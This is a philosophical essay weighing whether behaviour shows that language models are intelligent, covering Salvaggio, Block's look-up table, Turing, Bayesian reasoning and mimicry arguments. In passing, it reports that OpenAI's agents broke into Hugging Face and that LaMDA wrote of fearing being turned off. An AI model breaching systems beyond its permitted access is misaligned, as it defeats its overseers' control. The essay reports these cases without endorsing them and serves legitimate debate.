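Salvaggio supports his claim that no thought occurs in the model by describing what he believes happens instead. The model breaks up the user's prompt, expands it, passes it through a neural network and compresses the result into readable sentences. Developers tune the model so that these sentences look like a thoughtful expansion of the question. However many connections the network has, its output must be a reply to the prompt. In *What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, which introduces the essay to his newsletter's subscribers, he says more bluntly that the reply is merely the user's own text in disguise.

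Chen and colleagues praise language as a tool for compressing knowledge. Salvaggio replies that this is the trouble with language, because a writer can produce the compressed form without having the knowledge, and a reader will unpack it as if the writer had it. If he explained an astrophysics concept he had not mastered to a friend who knew no astrophysics, the friend might take him for an expert. He concludes that the human is "the first and last node in the network", writing the prompt and turning the reply into ideas. Some of these ideas may be new, because seeing one's own thoughts rearranged can suggest fresh interpretations, but on this view the novelty arises when the person reads the reply.

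This can't be quite right as a description of every reply, because a ten-word request can produce a long computer program, most of which was not in the request. Salvaggio partly allows for this when he says that the model's power is already present in language, which presumably includes the text in the model's training data.

Salvaggio had developed the idea in January while discussing an experiment. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in various texts with nonsense and asked language models to make sense of the result. Given "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", a model answered "He dragged a spare chair".

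In Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, Salvaggio considers two harder cases. The first is a passage about the Supremacy Clause, the part of the US Constitution that ranks federal law above state law. The researchers replaced most of the words with "BLANK", and the model still recognised the subject. Salvaggio thought it had retained the structure of the familiar wording. This explanation does not work for the second case, a Reddit post from the day of the experiment, which the model could not have seen. Its writer apologised for a dumb question and asked whether people in the Netherlands eat ontbijtspek, a kind of bacon, raw. Given the nonsense version, the model produced an apology for a basic question about whether MSG is considered safe to eat in the United States.

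The model got the food and the country wrong, but it identified from an arrangement of nonsense words that the question was about a food and a country. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas consider this kind of pattern-matching an ingredient of real intelligence. They also reject comparisons between language models and Wikipedia, which obviously can't think, because Wikipedia can't diagnose patients or do homework. In the Cybernetic Forests post, Salvaggio asks why those tasks should require thought when a model can do them by filling in blanks with statistically likely words. In his view, models transform text rather than write it, and the meaning is made in the prompt.

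The Reddit case partly supports Salvaggio, because the outline of the answer came from the prompt. But the model also needed something from its training to recognise that outline as a question about food. Salvaggio admits that nobody knows how such structures produce particular meanings, and he calls the result remarkable.

### Trust without proof

Salvaggio concedes that nobody can prove that other people think or feel. Unlike Chen and colleagues, he says we trust other people because we become familiar with their minds by examining the thinking behind their decisions, conferring with them and reaching conclusions together. He distinguishes this shared knowing from the knowledge in a book or on a hard drive, and from the complicated rules by which a language model transforms text. He leaves open whether a machine could ever take part in it, but says that none does now.

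Salvaggio fears that the public will take "AGI" to mean a machine that is aware of what it knows. People may then ask it questions that call for discernment and accept the answers as if someone had used discernment to reach them. He therefore finds it more helpful to ask what it means to know, and to believe that others know, than to ask whether a machine is intelligent.

This argument replies directly to Chen and colleagues, because it denies that we come to trust one another mainly through a record of solved problems. But it still depends partly on behaviour, since we examine a colleague's reasons through what she says and does. People can question a language model too.

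### Which claims depend on which

Salvaggio's claims do not form a single chain, so a critic who refutes one of them leaves several others standing.

| Claim | What it requires | If language models turned out to think |
|---|---|---|
| The commentary derives from functionalism | A particular reading of the commentary | Unaffected |
| The test is circular | Developers train models to show the signs that the test looks for | The test would still be a poor one |
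| A model behaves as if it knows | Behaviour can occur without knowledge | True, but needlessly cautious |
| The model reshapes the prompt | An account of how models work inside | Incomplete, since the reshaping would involve thought |
| The reader supplies the understanding | The model has none to supply | False, or true only of some replies |
| Calling models intelligent misplaces trust | People take the word to mean more than it should | True where people also assume awareness or good judgement |

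Salvaggio could most easily give up the claim about functionalism, because his charge of circularity applies to Chen and colleagues' evidence whatever theory of mind they hold.

The essay's title makes a stronger claim, that language models work without thought. Only Salvaggio's account of the prompt and the reader supports this claim. If that account is wrong, his charge of circularity supports only the weaker conclusion that we can't tell from a model's text whether it thinks. If the charge of circularity fails instead, perhaps because models also do well at tasks nobody trained them for, their success would be good evidence of intelligence, and he would need his account to show how they could succeed without it.

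Salvaggio's warning about trust depends least on the other claims. Even if language models have general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it, it would be a mistake to conclude from the label "AGI" that the models are aware of what they know.

### Language engines

In the newsletter introduction, Salvaggio suggests replacing the vocabulary of intelligence and thinking of the models "as language engines, rather than thinking machines". He doesn't use the term in the essay itself, and he gives no formal definition. He thinks language is remarkably powerful even without a mind behind it, and that the models use this power. People who saw them this way could ask whether rearranging language suits a particular job instead of assuming the models have a general aptitude. For instance, a town council that wanted a model to handle benefit claims would have to decide whether the job is to write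 letters or to judge people's circumstances.

That is a sensible question to ask of any system, whatever we call it. The name also suggests that the system doesn't think, but that depends on Salvaggio's account of the mechanism, because an engine that processes language might also understand some of it.

### Salvaggio's later writing

*Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), published two weeks after the essay, discusses agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Salvaggio acknowledges that agents are improving and can keep rewriting code until it works. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called language models "stochastic parrots" because they reproduce statistically likely patterns from their training data. Salvaggio thinks the description still holds, and he calls a group of models that feed one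 another text and code a "stochastic flock".

He also warns critics not to base their case on the models being useless, since a system that didn't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job. But he argues that because the models write code without thinking, nobody can reliably document the thinking behind it, so people should distrust the code until they have verified it. He imagines a household finance program that works for the single man who wanted it but leads to overdraft fees when a single mother uses it.

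Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) qualifies the metaphor. Starlings in a flock follow local rules, but some agent systems have a layer that coordinates the rest of the system, so researchers have to study the coordinators as well as the flock.

In *On Flocks*, a Cybernetic Forests post about an exchange with Bender, Salvaggio says he tells audiences that he thinks the text language models produce has meaning, a milder view than the word "parrot" might suggest. He has one small quibble with the 2021 paper's claim that the models work without any reference to meaning, since they do refer to it by some definitions in media studies. This is consistent with his essay, because a text can mean something to its readers even if nothing in the machine understands it.

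By September, Salvaggio had also become more relaxed about mental vocabulary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the intentional stance, in which we predict what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims, from the design stance, in which we predict it from what the thing was designed to do. In the Cybernetic Forests glossary, Salvaggio says it can be useful to ask what a model is "trying" to do, provided we also ask what its designers were trying to make it do. He reserves his criticism for what he calls radical intentionalism, which accepts only explanations from the intentional stance.

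His example is from 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Talk of "rogue" models drew attention away from OpenAI's decisions about how to contain them. The intentional stance is similar to the as-if description, since both treat a system as if it had beliefs. Salvaggio now allows a way of speaking that the February essay discouraged, but he still denies that the models think and calls them "erudite zombies".

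In November, Salvaggio (2026) extended the as-if description to evidence from inside the models. His article *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* examines a paper called *The Pain Axis*. *The Pain Axis* gave models sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger", followed by "I feel:", and recorded each model's internal state just before it answered. It then calculated the difference between these states and those produced by other prompts, including ones about anger, bad news and painless sensations. When it added this difference back into a model, the model wrote about worthlessness and failure even if the prompt only concerned putting something in a drawer.

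Salvaggio reads the paper as claiming only that the model behaves as if it experienced pain, and he points out that we can judge even that only through language. He recalls a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic amplified a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model began to answer as if it were the bridge, but nobody concluded that it was. He also notes that the pain prompts put the model in the position of the sufferer, so the difference may represent the pain of whoever is speaking in the text. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and says that it has not shown any conscious experience.

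The as-if description is convincing here because the experiment provides no evidence about how anything feels. It would be less convincing for thought, because an internal state that changed in response to conflicting evidence and led the model to check its answer would match much of Salvaggio's own definition of intelligence.

Five days later, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) questioned forecasts that AI systems will soon build ever better versions of themselves. He credits much of their recent progress in mathematics and coding to training with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the model's text led to a correct answer, and further training makes successful kinds of text more likely. He says this explanation does not diminish the models' abilities.

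This explanation is fuller than the one in the February essay, where the prompt explained most of the output and training mainly made the text look thoughtful. It also weakens the charge of circularity, because rewarding correct answers is different from rewarding text that sounds intelligent.

Salvaggio doubts that these gains carry over to research, where no automatic check can determine which question to pursue. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. The agents had to design and run experiments and evaluate the results, and the human researchers graded their work. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They did not respond to feedback and kept pursuing obviously fruitless approaches.

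Salvaggio uses this result against the forecasts, but it also nearly tests his definition of intelligence, since giving up a failing approach is a good example of producing and resolving doubt. Later agents may learn to do this, and he could then say that they merely behave as if they doubt. But if giving up a failing approach wouldn't be evidence of intelligence, these agents' failure to do so isn't evidence that they lack it.

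## Can behaviour alone show that a system is intelligent?

Salvaggio mainly describes functionalism as the view that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Philosophers usually call this view behaviourism. Later in the essay, Salvaggio gives a weaker description, saying that functionalists judge intelligence merely by collecting evidence of it. People can do that regardless of what they think a mind is.

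His label has some precedent. The computer scientist Drew McDermott notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson use the name "input-output functionalism" for the thesis that anything with the right behaviour has a mind. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reject that thesis, however, and the functionalism of Putnam and Lewis also requires the right relations among internal states.

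Chen and colleagues' argument in their *Nature* commentary requires only that broad and deep success makes intelligence likely enough to accept. Patrick Lin, commenting at Daily Nous after a quick look at the commentary, thought the argument depended crucially on behaviourism, which he considered a huge liability. Chen and colleagues write, however, that no single test is definitive but that "evidence accumulates". A behaviourist could say this, since a few tests never prove a general disposition, but so could someone who thinks intelligence is a hidden state of a brain or a program.

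The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Turing test distinguishes several ways that passing the test might bear on intelligence. Passing might logically guarantee that a system is intelligent, justify that conclusion given what else we know about the world, or only make it more probable. An imaginary counterexample can refute the guarantee, but a critic who wants to refute the claim about probability has to consider which systems could actually exist.

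### Was Turing a behaviourist?

Most readers take Turing's test to be behaviourist, as Wheeler (2020) notes in *Deceptive Appearances*. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges calls it an operational definition of thinking, which defines thinking by the result of a procedure. This fits how Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. But Turing also allowed that a machine might think so differently from people that it would fail the test. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, which McDermott quotes, he said that asking whether machines could pass was "not the same" as asking whether they think, though near enough for the discussion.

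People who see Turing as a functionalist can point to his remarks on electricity. Computers and nervous systems both use it, but Charles Babbage had planned a purely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, so Turing concluded that electricity could have no theoretical importance. He recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead, which is close to the idea of multiple realisability. But unlike Lewis, who wrote later, Turing did not define belief or pain by its causal role.

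Diane Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, argues that Turing was neither a behaviourist nor a believer in the computational theory of mind. Turing could have tested a machine's behaviour by giving it a set of problems. Instead, he designed a game in which a hidden machine, alongside a person, tries to deceive an interrogator, and the result is a fact about the interrogator. Proudfoot explains this design with a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

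Proudfoot reads Turing as treating intelligence like colour. Some philosophers hold that to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light. On her reading, Turing holds that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. She includes "in the actual world" because Turing knew that an enormous table of stored replies could succeed in theory, but he was interested in machines that somebody could build.

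Peter Millican reads the same 1948 passage as a warning against prejudice, and it is a short passage on which to base a theory of intelligence. But Proudfoot is surely right that Turing was not offering a definition. In her 2024 entry for the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, she quotes Turing as saying in the 1952 broadcast that he did not want to give one. The most useful reading for Chen and colleagues' purposes is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, on which success in the game makes intelligence more probable. A machine that deceives expert judges in many long conversations has a much better claim to intelligence than one that deceives a novice once.

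### Block's argument for psychologism

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is the best-known argument that no behaviour guarantees intelligence. Block defines psychologism as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, but one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently.

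Psychologism doesn't imply that minds unlike ours are unintelligent. It says only that at least one kind of processing is incompatible with intelligence, and many other kinds may be fine. Block asks us to imagine Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as if a designer had made other engineering choices. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide from this that the Martians were unintelligent.

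Before attacking the behaviourist definition of intelligence, Block improves it as much as he can.

| Intelligence is ... | Problem |
|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test | The test can go wrong, for example when a machine passes by luck |
| The disposition to pass it | The result depends on the judge |
| The disposition to reply sensibly to any remarks | An intelligent being may be paralysed or may prefer to seem stupid |
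| The capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks | Block's look-up table machine has this capacity |

Judges can be too harsh, failing an intelligent machine because they recognise its style, or they can be too gullible. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Because judges can err in both ways, Block removes them from the definition and assumes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a reply sensible without mentioning minds.

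Replacing "disposition" with "capacity" deals with the standard objections to behaviourism. A paralysed person and a clever person who plays the fool both still have the capacity to reply sensibly. It also seems impossible for an unintelligent system to have that capacity.

Block's machine is meant to be such a system. The number of different series of sentences that a person could type in an hour is huge but finite, because English has a finite number of words. Some of these series read as conversations in which at least one party always replies sensibly, and a very large team of programmers could in principle list them all. They might model the replies on one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, answering silly questions for her nephew.

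The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It continues like this for an hour. Whatever the interrogator types, the reply is sensible, so the machine satisfies the improved definition. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the only intelligence it shows is its programmers'.

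Block's machine, like a two-way radio, produces sensible remarks that somebody else thought of. But a radio needs a person at the other end to hear the questions, whereas Block's programmers finished before the conversation began, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine. The argument also applies beyond typed conversation. An intelligent Martian might have eyes that work like a film camera, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible series in a given time would be finite, so programmers could in principle list a response to each and put the list in a robot.

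### Objections and replies

Block rejects the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He argues that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. But when his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block's reply matters for language models because their engineers did not write their answers one by one.

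Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", which we ordinarily apply on the basis of what people say and do. Block answers with a story in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are really playing each other. He seems to be a genius until we learn his method, and then we change our minds about him without changing what we mean by the word.

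Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because it lacks a certain richness of processing, not because it echoes its programmers. It would be just as stupid, he thinks, if it had come into existence by accident, with no programmers to echo. This richness of processing may have something to do with applying abstract principles. He admits he can't say much more about what it is, and thinks he doesn't have to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

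Block considers it absurd to suppose that people might turn out to work like the machine, since nobody wrote down our conversations beforehand and put them in our heads. If people did work that way, he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent, but he compares asking what would follow in that case to asking an atheist what would follow if the atheist were God.

A critic might also object that the machine can manage only a test of limited length. Block replies that people have the same limit, because they die. The critic may say that people could go on forever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or tired. That may be true, but it is a claim about the mechanisms of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist can't use those mechanisms to define intelligence.

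The last objection came from Dennett. Researchers in artificial intelligence had observed that the number of possibilities a system must search often multiplies with each step of a problem, and that an intelligent system has to avoid being overwhelmed by them. Dennett proposed adding this requirement to the definition, so that intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly without being overwhelmed. Block answered that the new definition concedes psychologism, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

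Block also doubts that the addition would exclude every unintelligent system. A computer could work out your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would solve the same equations again and again, so a longer conversation need not cause a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks such a computer would imitate your philosophising without doing any philosophy, but he admits that he has not fully argued the point. He is confident only about the look-up table, which matters when critics apply his argument to language models.

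### How large the table would have to be

Suppose that messages are 50 words long and the vocabulary has 20,000 words. There are 20,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible messages is

20,000⁵⁰ = 2⁵⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 10²¹⁵

For comparison, McDermott puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle. The table would need about 5 × 10²⁹ entries in each of these volumes just to answer one opening message. Most of the possible messages are gibberish, but the table needs entries for them too, because an interrogator can type gibberish and a person would respond to it.

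The table would be enormous even without the gibberish. Block guesses that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott later calculated that a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. A language model with ten trillion adjustable numbers has only 10¹³, so no language model can be such a table. A model may have memorised some passages, but it has to work out most of its replies, and whether this amounts to thought is still disputed.

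Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, and such a definition fails if an unintelligent system could conceivably satisfy it. He never claimed that anyone could build his machine. Maudlin, who thinks the commentary leaves this objection unmet, writes at Daily Nous that the claim about the table's size is "true but beside the point". He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large it has to be is a separate, open question. He adds that we now have the answer, because language models are unintelligent systems that give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe.

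Maudlin is right that the look-up table's size can't save the definition. But when he discusses language models, he assumes that they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. Size also matters a great deal if behaviour is only evidence of intelligence. When a stranger gives us good answers for an hour, we needn't wonder whether she is a look-up table, because one that could do this wouldn't fit in the universe. But, as the encyclopedia notes, ruling out the table doesn't rule out every other way of imitating intelligence. A critic of the commentary therefore needs either an unintelligent system that could exist and would perform as well as a language model, or another reason for doubt, such as Maudlin's point that how engineers made a system affects what its behaviour shows.

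### Two attempts to rescue behaviour

Some philosophers deny that Block refuted even the definition. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

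This has some merit if behaviour includes more than words on a screen. When Aunt Bertha says that she is going to water the garden, we expect her to do it, but the machine only types. Block could reply with his robot, which would water the garden because its programmers had listed that response too. A behaviourist who rejects this reply would have to find some difference between what the robot does or would do and what Aunt Bertha does or would do, but Block designed the robot so that there is no such difference.

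McDermott questions whether the table is unintelligent. He agrees that if a team of actors had made up all the replies, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors with a delay. But somebody could also produce the table by first writing a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. Within an hour the program can pass through only a finite number of states, so one could convert it automatically into a table with the same replies. If the original program has beliefs, McDermott argues, we can't assume that the conversion destroys them.

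Block's defenders can answer that the conversion would have to work out in advance what the program would say in every possible conversation. Any thinking would happen then, and the table would only record the results, just as a printed table of logarithms records calculations already done. This seems the better view, but it supports McDermott's weaker claim that the table is less obviously stupid than Block supposed. The table seems obviously stupid partly because people picture a simple search and forget how much work went into making it.

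### Like behaviour from unlike processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a more practical objection to the *Nature* commentary. They argue that it treats behaviour as decisive without enough attention to the mechanism behind it, and they cite the lesson from cognitive psychology that quite different processes can produce similar behaviour. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also do this with photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about people.

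Unlike Block's machine, the pigeons are real, so this example bears on what behaviour makes probable. It shows that success at one task is weak evidence of general ability. But testing the pigeons on other tasks would show what they lack, and Chen and colleagues appeal to success in many fields. The example is therefore a better argument for wider testing than for distrusting behaviour altogether.

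Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they say that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into whether a system has the processes needed for judgement, error correction and reliable generalisation. We can observe whether a system corrects its errors, and we can test how well it generalises by giving it problems unlike those it has met before. A difference in process does not by itself show that a system lacks intelligence, because Block's Martians differ from us inside and are still intelligent. The critics have to show that the process in a language model leaves out something that intelligence requires. In their study of how people and models judge news sources, they try to find such a difference.

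### When an as-if description is good enough

Salvaggio takes "it behaves as if it knows the law" to claim less than "it knows the law". Interpretationists deny that the first claim is always weaker. On Dennett's version, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict from the intentional stance. Attributing beliefs to a stone doesn't help us predict what it will do, since we already know it will stay where it is. It helps a great deal with a chess opponent, because we can often predict her next move from what she wants and what she has noticed, while knowing nothing about her neurons.

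However, the as-if description has to predict the system's behaviour well. Suppose a model states a legal rule correctly, contradicts it when someone rewords the question, and then cites a case that doesn't exist. Treating the model as a lawyer who knows the rule would lead to bad predictions, so an interpretationist could agree with Salvaggio that the model doesn't know it. If a later model applied the rule correctly to new cases, noticed exceptions and withdrew claims it couldn't support, the interpretationist would say that it believed the rule, and would ask what was still missing that made Salvaggio's "as if" necessary.

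In recent work on language models, the philosopher David Chalmers takes a more cautious view. He says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs. Salvaggio could accept this term, since it lets him describe what a model does in detail without saying that it thinks. He would then have to explain what a quasi-belief lacks that a genuine belief has.

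Block's machine is a hard case for interpretationists, because treating it as if it were Aunt Bertha would predict its replies extremely well. They can either accept that it has beliefs, which few people find plausible, or add a condition about what happens inside it, as Dennett did when he told Block that he favoured the amended definition. With that condition, a good as-if description is not quite all there is to belief, though it may still be most of it for systems that could actually exist.

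### Doubt as a causal role

Salvaggio's own definition of intelligence, in terms of producing and resolving doubt, also refers to what happens inside, and Lewis's method can turn it into a functional definition. A deliberately tiny theory might say that conflicting evidence causes doubt, that doubt causes a search for more evidence, and that the result of the search ends the doubt and causes a judgement. Replacing the two mental terms with variables gives

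∃x₁ ∃x₂ (conflicting evidence causes x₁, x₁ causes a search for more evidence, and the result of the search ends x₁ and causes x₂)

On this theory, to doubt is to be in the state x₁. The doctor who doubts her diagnosis of flu is in such a state until the result of the blood test arrives. But so is a simple program that adds up a bill in two ways and checks the figures again if the totals differ. A functionalist would need a much fuller theory, in which doubt can concern almost any subject, draws on memory and competes with other aims, such as saving time. Functionalists expect to be able to supply this extra detail about the role of doubt.

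The look-up table machine doesn't satisfy even the tiny theory. If the interrogator contradicts himself, the machine may type "Are you sure?", but only its place in the list changes, and it has no state of doubt that makes it look for evidence. A functionalist can therefore agree with both Salvaggio and Block that it isn't intelligent. Block did intend his argument to trouble functionalists, but mainly those who defend a friend with little men in his head by saying that only behaviour matters. Functionalists who care about internal organisation don't need that defence.

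Salvaggio could insist that real doubt has to feel like something. Functionalists have more difficulty explaining feelings, but he would then be asking whether the machine is conscious. He would also need to explain why a system that resolved its doubts without feeling them would lack intelligence. If he doesn't require the feeling, whether language models meet his definition is a factual question. Researchers can observe whether a model changes its answer when given conflicting evidence, but they have to look inside it to learn whether the conflict produces a state that leads it to check.

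## Does building a system to sound human spoil the evidence?

Salvaggio calls it circular to evaluate language models with the same tests that AI companies use to build them. Taken literally, this objection would also rule out sound engineering tests. Engineers can design a bridge to carry forty tonnes and then test it by driving forty tonnes across it, because carrying the load is what a strong bridge does. Building something to pass a test is a problem when it can pass without having the ability being tested. For example, a man who has memorised an eye chart can recite every line whether or not he can see it, so an optician can't use his score to judge his eyesight.

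Building a system to pass a test therefore spoils the evidence only when the test relies on a sign that can occur without the thing being tested for. Salvaggio's criticism holds if sensible text can occur without thought, and if training produces such text whether or not the system thinks.

### Imitation fruit

Tim Maudlin gives the reasoning behind this in a comment at Daily Nous. He agrees that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, but he regards this as an inference to the best explanation, which has to take account of all the available information, including where the behaviour came from. We understand intelligence first from our own case, and attribute it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something similar. When a student answers well, it matters that she has an ordinary human brain and isn't looking up the answers on a phone.

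Maudlin compares this with buying fruit. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell whether fruit is real. It would not be enough if many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit and some of it might be on the shelf. Looking more carefully would then not be prejudice. A shopper could also bite into an apple to find out whether it was real, because the makers of wax apples imitate the look and not the taste. Imitation spoils only the evidence that its makers tried to reproduce, or that came along with what they tried to reproduce.

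Chen and colleagues ask why people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, but refuse to say the same of a language model. Maudlin would find the inference to intelligence much more plausible for an alien, even one made of silicon, because the alien presumably evolved somewhat as we did and no large team of engineers built it. He applies the same rule to both and gets different results because the evidence differs.

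*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends the opposite view about consciousness. It argues that if a machine were indistinguishable from a person in every interaction, anyone who treated the two differently would have to rely on something outside the interaction, and therefore on metaphysical commitments. They would have to rely on something outside the interaction, but it need not be metaphysical. A bank clerk who rejects a perfect-looking note after learning that it came off a counterfeiter's press is also relying on something other than the note's appearance, namely where it was printed.

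### The charge in numbers

Bayes's rule shows how much an origin can matter. Let I be the hypothesis that a system is intelligent and E the behaviour we observe. Then

P(I | E) = P(E | I) × P(I) / [P(E | I) × P(I) + P(E | not I) × P(not I)]

P(I) is the probability we gave to the hypothesis beforehand, called the prior. P(E | I) is the chance that an intelligent system would behave in this way, and P(E | not I) is the chance that an unintelligent one would. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with a prior of 0.2 and thinks an intelligent system would show the behaviour 90% of the time. If an unintelligent system would show it only 1% of the time, the result is

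(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.188 ≈ 0.96

Now suppose that developers have trained the system on a vast amount of sensible text, so that it would write sensibly 80% of the time even without intelligence. The result becomes

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The system has done the same thing in both cases. In the second, the observer has learned almost nothing, since her probability that the system is intelligent has risen only from 0.2 to 0.22. Because that probability hasn't fallen, the charge gives her no reason to think the system unintelligent. With these figures, she should think intelligence more likely than not only if an unintelligent system would show the behaviour less than 22.5% of the time.

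Chen and colleagues rely on evidence from many tests, and how fast that evidence accumulates depends on how often an unintelligent system would pass. If it would pass each test 10% of the time, two independent tests are enough to raise the probability that a system is intelligent from 0.2 to about 0.95. The same increase takes 37 independent tests if an unintelligent system would pass each one 80% of the time. Tests of fluent writing are hardly independent, because the training that enables a model to write a good essay also enables it to write a good letter of condolence.

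Feser's comparison of AI with stage magic takes the same reasoning to an extreme, since a better trick does not make real magic any more likely. But most people give real magic a probability of about zero before the show begins, and under Bayes's rule a prior of zero stays at zero whatever happens on stage. Someone who starts at 0.2 for machine intelligence can still change their estimate in response to evidence. The comparison will persuade those who already agree with Feser that computers cannot think. Everyone else can still accept Maudlin's weaker point, that we should discount a display when somebody designed it to look that way.

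Much of the dispute is about how often an unintelligent system trained on human text would pass for an intelligent one, and nobody has measured this.

### Gaming and mimicry

The most careful philosophical arguments that building a system to sound human spoils the evidence concern sentience (the capacity to feel) and consciousness. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe what they call the gaming problem in an essay for Aeon, republished by York University's news site YFile (2023). They start from research on animals, in which scientists look for markers of pain. For example, an animal may nurse a wound until it heals, or it may give up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus only when that stimulus is severe enough. No marker is decisive, but each makes it more probable that the animal feels pain.

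Language models undermine this method. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, leaked conversations in which the company's model LaMDA wrote of a very deep fear of being turned off, and he came to believe that it was sentient. Such words would be evidence of fear if a person wrote them, but LaMDA's training data was full of descriptions of feelings that other people had found believable, and its designers meant it to produce what a human might say. Andrews and Birch conclude that its words lose their value as evidence of feeling. They think the same would be true if a model interrupted a request for soldering-iron advertisements to plead for recognition, because plenty has been written about what a sentient machine would say, including their own essay.

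An octopus has no such training data from which to copy pain markers, so if it shows many different ones, the best explanation is that it feels pain. Andrews and Birch would therefore look for features of a machine's internal design that it cannot copy from its training data, although they think current theories of consciousness cannot yet identify which features matter. If a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain showed the animal's pain markers, however, they would take the possibility of pain seriously, because the emulation would reproduce the organisation behind the behaviour.

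In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) explain why copying has this effect. Their standard example is the monarch butterfly, which is toxic and which birds avoid, and the viceroy butterfly, which has evolved to look like it. A monarch's wing colours indicate poison, but a viceroy has the same colours because of how birds react to monarchs, whether or not the viceroy is poisonous. Mimicry in general needs an original, a mimic and an audience. The mimic has the visible feature because the audience takes that feature, in the original, as a sign of something else. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on fits this description, and it does not intend to greet anyone.

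On the paper's account, a language model is also a mimic. Asked for the capital of California, a model may answer "Sacramento" because people have written that Sacramento is the capital, and because its designers expected users to read the answer as language. We can infer that a person who gives this answer knows it, but we need a further argument to infer the same about the model. The paper concludes only that we should by default regard sophisticated aliens as conscious but withhold judgement about mimics, even when both behave equally well. But the Sacramento example concerns knowledge, so the reasoning extends to Salvaggio's case of the bar exam.

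Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a mimic may have what it seems to have. If the easiest way for a butterfly to grow monarch-like wings were to produce a poison, the mimic would be poisonous. Similarly, a model might imitate people by acquiring internal states like theirs. This becomes more likely as the audience becomes harder to fool. They say the obvious way for a system to act reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. In Bayesian terms, a harder task lowers the chance that an unintelligent system would succeed, however its developers trained it.

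The arguments are also weaker for intelligence than for feeling. A system can write "I am afraid" without being afraid, and readers can't tell from the sentence alone. It can also write "wait, let me reconsider" without reconsidering, since people write that all the time and a model can pick it up from them. But if a system says it has found the mistake in a proof, a mathematician can check whether it has.

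### What training rewards

Salvaggio's claim that engineers design language models to deceive functionalists is stronger than any of this. Whether anything like it is true depends on the stage of training.

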